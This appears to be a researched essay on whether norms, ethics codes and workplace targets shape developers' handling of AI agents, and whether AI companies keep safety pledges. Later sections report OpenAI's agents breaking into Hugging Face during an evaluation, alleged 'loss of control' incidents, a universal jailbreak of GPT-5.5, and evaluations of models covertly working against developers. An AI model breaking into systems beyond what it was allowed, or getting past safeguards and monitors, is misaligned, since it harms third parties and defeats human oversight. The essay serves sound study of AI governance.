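Researchers studying norms and AI have mostly asked how to make people more willing to use AI. Many people avoid algorithms even when the algorithms outperform humans, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Bogard and Shu (2022), in *Algorithm aversion and the aversion to counter-normative decision procedures*, argued that much of this aversion comes from a reluctance to depart from what is normal. According to Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, people in Bogard and Shu's experiments on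 medical decisions and sports predictions regretted a bad outcome more when they had gone against the usual way of deciding. When using an algorithm was the norm and people followed it, the aversion turned into a preference for the algorithm.

Kornowicz and colleagues tried to repeat this finding in an office scenario and to see whether it mattered who set the norm. They recruited UK participants through Prolific and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding 71 who failed an attention check or read the story implausibly fast. Each participant imagined being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis and can either ask a senior analyst or use an AI tool. The employee sees what others usually do, picks one option and submits the report. The client then complains that the report is poor.

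The researchers randomly varied three details of the story: whether the norm was to use AI or to ask the analyst, whether the employee saw it in colleagues or in a superior, and whether the employee followed it. Participants then rated the employee's regret from 1 to 5. The averages below combine the colleague and superior versions.

| | Norm: ask the analyst | Norm: use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employee used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
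| Employee asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

Participants regretted the failure more when the employee had used AI, whatever the norm. The gap was 1.13 points when others usually asked the analyst and 0.65 points when they usually used AI, so the norm weakened the aversion but did not reverse it. In Bogard and Shu's work, the norm had reversed it. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the stakes may explain the difference, since a medical error is worse than a disappointed client. They also measured regret with five questions, while Bogard and Shu sometimes used only one.

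Nearly all of the norm's effect was on the regret of employees who had used AI. Those who asked the analyst felt about the same regret whether they followed the office habit or went against it. This may be because using AI is easier to defend when everyone else does it, while consulting an experienced human is easy to defend in any office. Whether the norm came from colleagues or a superior made no significant difference, but the story gave little detail about the superior's authority, and the researchers deliberately left out any sign of what either approved of.

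This experiment measured imagined regret rather than conduct, because participants read what the employee in the story had decided and made no choice themselves. Kornowicz and colleagues conclude that a wish to avoid regret is central to why people imitate others in decisions about AI. That is plausible, since people who expect to regret an unusual choice have a reason not to make it, but their data cannot confirm it. A test would have to let participants choose between the analyst and the AI after learning what their colleagues do.

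If the result carries over to agents, a developer whose agent wipes a directory may blame herself less when everyone on her team approves commands without reading them, and so have less reason to change her habits. A company that advertises how many of its engineers use agents, to encourage the rest, could give them the same excuse. This is only a hypothesis, because no participant in the experiment was handling a risky action.

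### Obeying a rule set by an AI

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) did measure conduct, testing whether people obey rules and whether it matters that an AI set them. In the experiment, 977 Americans played a short online game. Each player started with 20 coins worth 10 cents each, and one disappeared every second until the player pressed a button to keep the rest. Players could press it at any time, but a rule asked them to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus. This took 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20. There was no penalty for breaking the rule, and nobody else gained or lost money either way.

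Half of the players learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half that a fellow user of the recruitment site had. The rule's origin made practically no difference: 64.3% obeyed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% obeyed the human's. An equivalence test supported the conclusion that any true difference was smaller than 6.7 percentage points. Players felt much less close to ChatGPT than to other people, but this did not make them less obedient.

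Suri and colleagues also tested how far players' obedience depended on other people. They asked players whether they would follow the rule if at most 20% of others disapproved of breaking it, if 21 to 40% did, and so on up to 100%. They then asked the same about the share of others who followed the rule. Players had a reason to answer truthfully because their answers could affect their bonuses.

| Share of other players | Rule set by ChatGPT: would obey | Rule set by a human: would obey |
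|---|---|---|
| 0–20% disapprove of breaking it | 44% | 44% |
| 81–100% disapprove of breaking it | 74% | 80% |
| 0–20% follow it | 44% | 47% |
| 81–100% follow it | 66% | 70% |

A rise from 44% to 74% is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.7, far above the average effect in any of the reviews of norm messages. The effect was probably larger partly because players answered five questions in a row in which only the share of others changed, so they could hardly overlook it. A patient may throw a letter away or forget it before the appointment. This explanation fits focus theory, according to which a norm influences people mainly while they are paying attention to it.

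Real messages also seldom change beliefs by so much. Players guessed on average that about 67% of others had followed the rule, when the true figure was 64%. Announcing the true figure would have lowered their estimate by about three points and, judging by how strongly their answers depended on what others did, reduced obedience by about one percentage point. People can care a great deal about what others do and still barely react to an accurate message, because their estimate was already roughly right.

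The surveys of permission habits do not show whether developers are as well informed about each other, so nobody yet knows whether a published figure would be higher or lower than they expect, or about the same. A company could find out with little effort by asking its engineers to estimate the share of colleagues who disapprove of unread approvals before it publishes the real figure. The figure is worth publishing mainly if most of the estimates are too low.

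In the coin game, disapproval seems to have mattered somewhat more than behaviour, the opposite of the ranking by Albarracín and colleagues. This may be partly because players always answered about disapproval first. The game also differs greatly from a working day with an agent. Players followed one simple rule once, at a known cost, and could see exactly when they had complied. A developer may have to use judgement to read dozens of commands in an afternoon.

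None of these studies gave developers or other users a norm message and then recorded how they handled an agent's risky actions. Anthropic's test with planted commands is the closest model for such a trial, but the trial would need many more people. Researchers would need about 3,700 testers, each seeing one dangerous command, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 13.6% to 17%, the improvement implied by the uncorrected health average. With Anthropic's 1,053 testers split into two groups, they could reliably detect only a rise to about 20% or more. If a trial of that size or smaller found no effect, the message could still have raised refusals to 17%.

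## Do codes of ethics and workplace standards change engineers' decisions?

Reading a code of ethics made no detectable difference to developers' answers in an experiment with 168 students and professionals, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Interviews suggest that many engineers already recognise ethical problems but work for employers who reward other things. Engineers do respond to some workplace demands. One software company set a target of doubling output with AI, and output doubled, but much of the rise seems to have come from using the tools and little from announcing the target.

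### An experiment with the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does so with 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

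Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. This group saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The control group read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture. Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes (short stories that end in a decision) by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. Most vignettes came from dilemmas that developers had described on an online forum.

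One vignette resembled a real dispute in which an engineer at Waymo, a self-driving car company, took code home and later left for its competitor Uber. Participants could either download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay later at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay, whether or not they had seen the code of ethics. Among the students, 93% of those who had seen it and 94% of those who had not chose to stay. Most people gave the cautious answer without seeing the code of ethics, so it could have improved the results only slightly.

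Seeing the code made no significant difference to answers on any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. The largest gap among professionals was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of those who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the control group. That gap would probably have been significant on its own. But with 11 independent questions, there is about a 43% chance of at least one "significant" difference by luck, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The students' answers to the same question also suggest luck, since 45% of those who had seen the code and 47% of the others chose the first option.

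### What the result can rule out

On most of these questions, the experiment can rule out a very large effect but not a smaller one that would still be useful. When a question splits people evenly, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups of professionals is about 19 percentage points in either direction, and for the two groups of students it is about 25. So even if both groups of professionals had answered identically, the code could still have changed the decisions of almost one in five. An effect as large as the uncorrected average for norm messages in health would move a 50% share to about 56%, and this experiment would almost certainly have missed it.

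The researchers also tested each vignette separately. A combined score across all 11 would have made it easier to detect an effect if the code made people slightly more careful in each one.

Others have drawn firmer conclusions from the result than it supports. Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, but NC State titled its press release *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*. In the release, Murphy-Hill said only that the team was "unable to find any effect". *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the experiment as support for the view that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions, but adds no new test of that view. Somewhat better support comes from an earlier experiment with business students by Cleek and Leonard, on which McNamara and colleagues modelled theirs,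 and which also found no significant effect.

A single reading is also probably not a fair test of a code. Both groups had read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to that general message. It could not measure what happens when colleagues discuss a code, refer to it in an argument with a manager, or see someone face consequences for breaking it. In Bicchieri's terms, participants learned that a rule existed but not whether their imaginary colleagues followed it or expected them to. Participants also only said what they would do, and their answers had no consequences for them.

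The content of codes may also be a problem. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites earlier research showing that codes such as the ACM's often lack guidance that people can act on. A developer cannot tell from a general duty to avoid harm whether to approve a command she only half understands. A team rule requiring developers to check which files a deletion command affects before they approve it would be easier to follow, and colleagues could more easily tell when someone had broken it.

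Engineers may remember a scandal better than a principle. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions affair, in which diesel cars polluted less when their software detected an official test. Judging by the answer counts, 43% of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 38% of those who had not. When the researchers asked about news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of them was willing to write the software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing.

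McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting decisions to well-known scandals might work better than a code. However, they did not randomly assign who knew about the Volkswagen scandal, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, developers who knew of incidents with AI agents reported less careful approvals. Neither result shows how telling people about an incident would affect their decisions.

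### Having a code and enforcing it

Research on codes in other occupations is more encouraging but inconsistent. Among the earlier studies of simulated decisions that McNamara and colleagues list, six found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two found no significant effect. This count weights small and large studies equally, and publication bias may have inflated the number of positive results. Harrington's 1996 study, which is closer to software work, found that codes did little to stop information systems employees from misusing computers, for example by writing viruses or breaking into systems. An employee's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

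Codes also differ in whether they are enforced. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a 2010 meta-analysis of unethical decisions at work by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, separates having a code from enforcing it. The ACM experiment varied only the presence of a code, because nobody at the imaginary company would check what the lead developer had done. The result therefore has little bearing on an employer that audits a sample of approvals and discusses the failures with the people responsible. It is more relevant to an employer that only emails its staff a policy, which is a common way to publish a norm.

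### Awareness without the power to act

A code or policy can improve decisions by informing people, but many engineers may not lack information. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, analysed interviews with AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. They used grounded theory, building their categories from what interviewees said instead of starting with a hypothesis. The main category was "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Engineers knew about the harms AI can cause and often wanted to prevent them, but could not act on that concern. One participant said that colleagues' concerns were all valid and that "none of them get raised".

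Engineers' silence can also hide a norm they share. If nobody raises a concern, each engineer may conclude that nobody else has one, which is how pluralistic ignorance persists. Publishing engineers' private views could correct this mistake, but it would not give any of them the authority to delay a release.

Vlasceanu and colleagues identify five mechanisms that stop awareness from affecting outcomes. Other research provides examples of how each might work. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) collect much of this research in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of people who build AI products.

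- Responsibility fragmentation means that engineers who work far from the end users have little sense of owning the outcome. In the interviews for *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), some participants noticed an ethical problem and then treated it as a matter for someone else in the chain of development.
- Compliance displacement occurs when tools and checkboxes take the place of judgement. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, and used the results to justify their model.
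- Incentive misalignment means that leaders reward speed more than rigour. In older studies, staff who documented how they had built and tested a model usually did so on their own initiative and seldom got any credit for it.
- Financial displacement is the gradual loss of ethical motivation under commercial pressure. Medical experts who worked with AI companies worried that profit and speed to market conflicted with patient care. An engineer who faces the same conflict at every launch may eventually stop bringing it up.
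- Institutional skill mismatch arises when employers ask engineers for ethical judgements that they have no training to make. Some tried to remove sex bias from a model by deleting sex from its data, although a model can often infer a person's sex from other details.

Some participants in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* wanted to act but lacked the means, while others had decided that the problem was not theirs. More authority would help the first group. The second group might need a norm that makes clear whose job it is to object, which a published standard could provide.

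Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude from their interviews that responsible AI has become "compliance theatre", in which governance tools signal responsibility without providing it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on 25 interviews with ethics staff at technology companies and on observation of industry workshops, also reports a gap between companies' stated policies and their practices, which it calls "decoupling". Without structural change, ethics staff had to rely on persuasion and diplomacy to get anything done.

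Interviews can reveal mechanisms that a questionnaire might miss, but they cannot show how common or strong those mechanisms are. Engineers also have an obvious reason to describe themselves as concerned and their employers as the obstacle. Vlasceanu and colleagues found the same pattern in all their participants, which makes it look robust, but it also means they had no comparison group of engineers who shared these concerns and acted on them. Without one, it is hard to know which mechanism made the difference.

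Their method also cannot establish their claim that more ethics training will not fix the problem, because they did not train anyone and observe the result. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the researchers plan a larger survey to test their findings. Experiments would help more. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments.

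### What managers say and what colleagues do

Researchers who study accidents in industry and medicine use the term "safety climate" for workers' shared beliefs about how much their organisation values safety. An engineer can read the official policy in a document, but she has to watch her managers and colleagues to learn what happens when the policy conflicts with a deadline.

Most of the evidence from AI companies concerns managers. In a review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. In one study, an organisation told its staff to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, instead of actively looking for harmful biases. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, employers often formally required fairness testing but provided few people who knew how to do it, so the testing remained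 improvised. In a software vendor's survey, reported in IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture*, 14% of respondents said they had reported an AI error to a leader who told them to keep it quiet.

Policies have nevertheless had some influence. Several practitioners in the United States and Britain said they first understood the importance of responsible AI when their company introduced a policy on it. Deng and colleagues also found that recent studies describe more routine testing and documentation than studies from before 2023. Some developers had made a habit of testing for fairness, especially where their employer helped them learn the tools. These findings are consistent with the idea that published standards raise awareness and practical support helps developers act on it, though companies that offer support may have been more committed from the start.

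Colleagues matter too, but these studies provide less evidence of how much. Practitioners often learn responsible AI work from mentors and peers on the job, and a newcomer could just as easily learn from them to approve commands without reading them. In the office scenario that Kornowicz et al. tested, the norm had much the same effect whether it came from colleagues or a superior. That may not hold in real offices, where a manager sets deadlines and decides on promotions. Staff may also be more willing to tell an interviewer about a bad manager than about bad habits they share with their team.

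Developers who work with AI agents may not yet have much of a shared standard to pass on, since those Wu and colleagues surveyed seemed to follow individual habits. A team lead who reads requests carefully, and says so when she refuses one, could therefore have more influence than she would if the team already had an established habit, though this is only a guess.

### A target that developers met

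In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its developers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company would judge progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer each month, meaning proposed code changes that were added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

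The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if people had split their work to raise the count. New features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. At most a fifth of the gain came from developers working on more days.

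Output barely changed when the email went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more. He and colleagues estimated this by comparing the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. With strict controls for the calendar month, they estimated a gain of about 46% at the level of use in April 2026, well below the doubling in the raw data. This estimate is still uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

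The researchers did not estimate the target's separate effect. It applied to everyone from the same date, so they could not separate its effect from those of other company-wide changes at that time. One was the introduction of Claude Code, which most developers adopted over the following months. He and colleagues think the target triggered this adoption. That is plausible, but a popular new tool with no spending limit might have spread quickly anyway.

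Software teams have long expected a colleague to review each change, but this standard meanwhile weakened at the company. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% in early 2025 to 68% by April 2026. The share that received at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

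Some of this was due to company policy rather than careless reviewers, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and those who made AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures could still miss security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain. Such reassuring short-term results can also let a practice become normal before anyone knows its long-term harms.

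### Do measurement and reward explain the difference?

The target and the ACM code differ in too many ways to conclude that the target succeeded because the company measured output, or that the code failed because nobody measured ethics. The code was tested with a questionnaire, while the target was in place for ten months in a real workplace. The developers who were given the target also had a powerful tool that made the desired conduct easier, whereas a code of ethics usually asks people to do something slower or less convenient.

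The timing of the rise suggests that measurement was not the whole explanation. Developers who had not yet adopted AI faced the same target, so if measurement alone had caused the rise, output should have jumped across the company in the first weeks. Instead, estimates of the change linked to the announcement ranged from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 10%, depending on the statistical model. The effect of reward is harder to assess because He and colleagues describe a metric and a deadline but no bonus or penalty attached to them, though employees may well have assumed that their numbers would matter for promotion. Other employers have been more explicit about consequences. Coinbase, for example, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

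Documentation provides better evidence that rewards change what engineers do. Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners now have performance targets that include documenting model evaluations, and that these targets have kept them doing it. Many studies from earlier years, when few employers rewarded such work, found little of it. Those studies covered different companies, and regulation was tightening over the same period, so rewards may not explain the whole difference. But documentation was laborious, and no new tool had suddenly made it easy, so it is a closer parallel to reading permission requests than a target for writing more code is.

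He and his colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of code review as well as for output. A target for coverage alone would be easy to meet, because a change counts as reviewed even if the reviewer approves it without reading it. A coverage target for an agent's permission requests would be just as easy to meet, because every request already gets an answer. An employer that wants staff to read what they approve needs a measure that falls when they don't, such as the share of planted errors they catch.

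## Do AI companies keep their published safety commitments, and do their staff act on them?

AI companies have a fair record of keeping promises to publish documents and set up teams, but a poor record of keeping promises to pause when risks become too high. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Whether any of these commitments changes what engineers do is mostly unknown. The main assessments rely heavily on what companies disclose, and none compares staff behaviour before and after a commitment.

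### How a promise could reach an engineer's desk

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid. A week before launch, an engineer sees a test result suggesting that the new model might do that. What happens next depends partly on whether the promise gives anyone the authority to delay the launch.

OpenAI tried to provide that authority in its first Preparedness Framework, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Staff would score each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. According to CNN's *OpenAI says its board has final say on safety* (2023), the company could deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below. The chief executive would decide, the board could overrule him, and the scoring team had just four members, according to Axios'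 *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). An engineer with a worrying result could supply evidence, but only people several levels above her could stop the launch.

Executives still tend to have the final say over whether a model is deployed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies, recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. They also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. Vlasceanu and colleagues interviewed engineers who saw harms but could not prevent them. A threshold helps such engineers only if it gives the power to act to someone who will listen to them.

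An engineer without authority can still quote a company's promise in an internal argument. Mikita Balesni, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says he did this in autumn 2026, while outside evaluators were negotiating with the company for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators access like an employee's. By his account, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, nobody had a good answer. This is one side of a dispute, since OpenAI dismissed Balesni that week and he and the company give different reasons for it. The terms OpenAI later announced were still narrower than Altman's promise.

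Public promises also give managers something to lose. When OpenAI announced those terms in November, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compared the terms with what Altman had said and quoted researchers who thought they fell far short. A manager who expects such coverage has a reason to keep a promise even if she does not care about it. The pressure is weaker for anything journalists cannot see, such as what an engineer does with a test result.

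Safety commitments may also affect who applies to work at a company. A company known for strict commitments probably attracts cautious engineers, who would be careful whatever the policy said. Its staff might then behave better than a rival's even if the commitments hadn't changed how any of them work.

### What the scorecards measure

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team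 settled the rest.

The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

| Part of the commitments | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
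| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Companies did well where disclosure also helps them sell. Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage a company to report what its model can do. The commitment on watermarking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies made no such models and most of those got full marks automatically. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 84%. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the lower figure.)

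A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. A company might guard its model weights closely and have good reason not to publish how. A point can also overstate a company's record, because the researchers credited a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

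The indicator on trust and safety teams comes closest to measuring staff conduct. Google and Inflection met it by including safety assessments in their launch preparations and authorising the teams to block malicious users. But the score does not measure whether anyone on those teams ever delayed a launch, or whether engineers elsewhere in those companies took the teams seriously.

Compliance with the commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check, at least in part. Twenty companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework explaining what they would do if a model reached those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that a year and a half later, eight of the twenty had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories. One of those three, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai),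 still had none when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. With so many frameworks missing, there is little reason to assume that companies kept the harder promises any better.

The Future of Life Institute's index, the most recent independent one, covers more than written promises. Its staff gathered public material and survey answers from nine companies on 37 indicators, and seven experts then graded each company in six areas. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade in any area was a B+, for sharing information, and no company got above a D+ for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control, according to the Institute's summary.

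The panel concluded that leaders' statements about safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not reliably indicate what the companies do. The experts based this judgement on weights they chose themselves, and some of them are outspoken critics of the industry. One, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous". The panel's grades are still useful for comparing companies, but none of its members observed engineers at work.

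An audit could come closer to showing whether staff act on a commitment. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a company or its adviser could turn each commitment into a control, a specific procedure that a reviewer can test, as is already common in finance. The paper also warns that judging commitments without this step leaves much open to interpretation. A promise to restrict access to model weights, for example, could become a monthly check of a list of authorised staff against the access log, which, unlike a published policy, would show what people did.

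### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged not to release a model that tests showed was too dangerous until it had sufficient safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

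That condition suggests that the reason is competition. On this view, if one careful developer stops while the rest continue, it loses customers, researchers and influence, and dangerous models arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. This is consistent with the position Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took in September, when he called for slower development and for companies to coordinate on it.

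The Institute's reviewers were unpersuaded. They called the retreat by Anthropic and its rivals a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and recommended that Anthropic reverse its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have anything durable to replace it. Critics can also point out that competition was the most obvious threat to the pledge from the start, and that a promise to pause gives little protection in a close race if it lapses when rivals are close.

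In Bicchieri's terms, Anthropic replaced something like a personal norm with a preference that depends on what others do. If every leading company sets the same condition and none is far ahead, none will pause, even if all would prefer that everyone did. An unconditional pledge could break that deadlock, but only if rivals followed it. The index describes four companies moving in the opposite direction. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed, were stricter. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

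When a company revises a promise, it becomes hard to say whether the company has kept its word, though revising openly is arguably better than quietly breaking the promise. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define a safety level called ASL-4 by the time it had a model at the level below, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released an ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, without the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise required for ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. An assessor would therefore find a breach under the original policy but not under the current one.

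Anthropic has kept more modest promises. In 2025 the company itself confirmed that it had set up the executive risk council and in-house security team it had promised, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Setting up a council, however, is a task a company can finish, and it costs far less than halting a product.

The new policy relies more on published Risk Reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models' risks are acceptable. Outsiders can at least check the argument. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the February report's section on AI research and development and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of problems with its sample size,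 questions and framing. METR's criticism could embarrass Anthropic, but METR had no power to delay a model.

### OpenAI's threshold and GPT-6 Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI acted on a published threshold, which meant some of its staff had to stop work. This followed a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls.

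*Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, the company classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level and said only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests.

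The published threshold helps explain why the response took this form. It named the danger in advance, and the limits on access applied to the capability that the threshold covers. OpenAI had also used its levels as a precaution, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity in February, five months before the attack.

The July incident probably explains more about the timing and breadth of the pauses. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had likely carried out the attack, and it announced the restrictions on Astra less than three weeks later. The training pause also went beyond one model's hacking skills. Axios reported the training pause in August under the title *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and OpenAI would have had less need to rewrite its rules if they had already specified what to do.

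The two explanations overlap because the attack was also evidence of capability. If its agents could already break into a real company, OpenAI's next model was more likely to cross a cybersecurity threshold. A clearer test would be a model that reached the Critical level when there had been no recent attack and no journalists were asking about one.

Releasing a model at the Critical level does not necessarily breach the 2023 framework, because the old limits applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and OpenAI has since updated the framework. The important question is whether the safeguards work, and outsiders cannot always check. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the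 final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Engineers working on Astra received the threshold as an instruction from their superiors, so their compliance is weak evidence of how they handle risks that nobody senior has noticed. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises the complaint). The claim about culture is still only an allegation, but if the state has evidence for it, the case could reveal more about staff conduct than any scorecard has.

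### Letting evaluators inside

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised to match him. By mid-November, both men's companies had agreements with evaluators, but the terms were quite different.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

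OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
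| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

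Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not leave the company with the final say on so much. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.) The article also reported that outside investigators had limited access after the July attack. They had six days on site in total and so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

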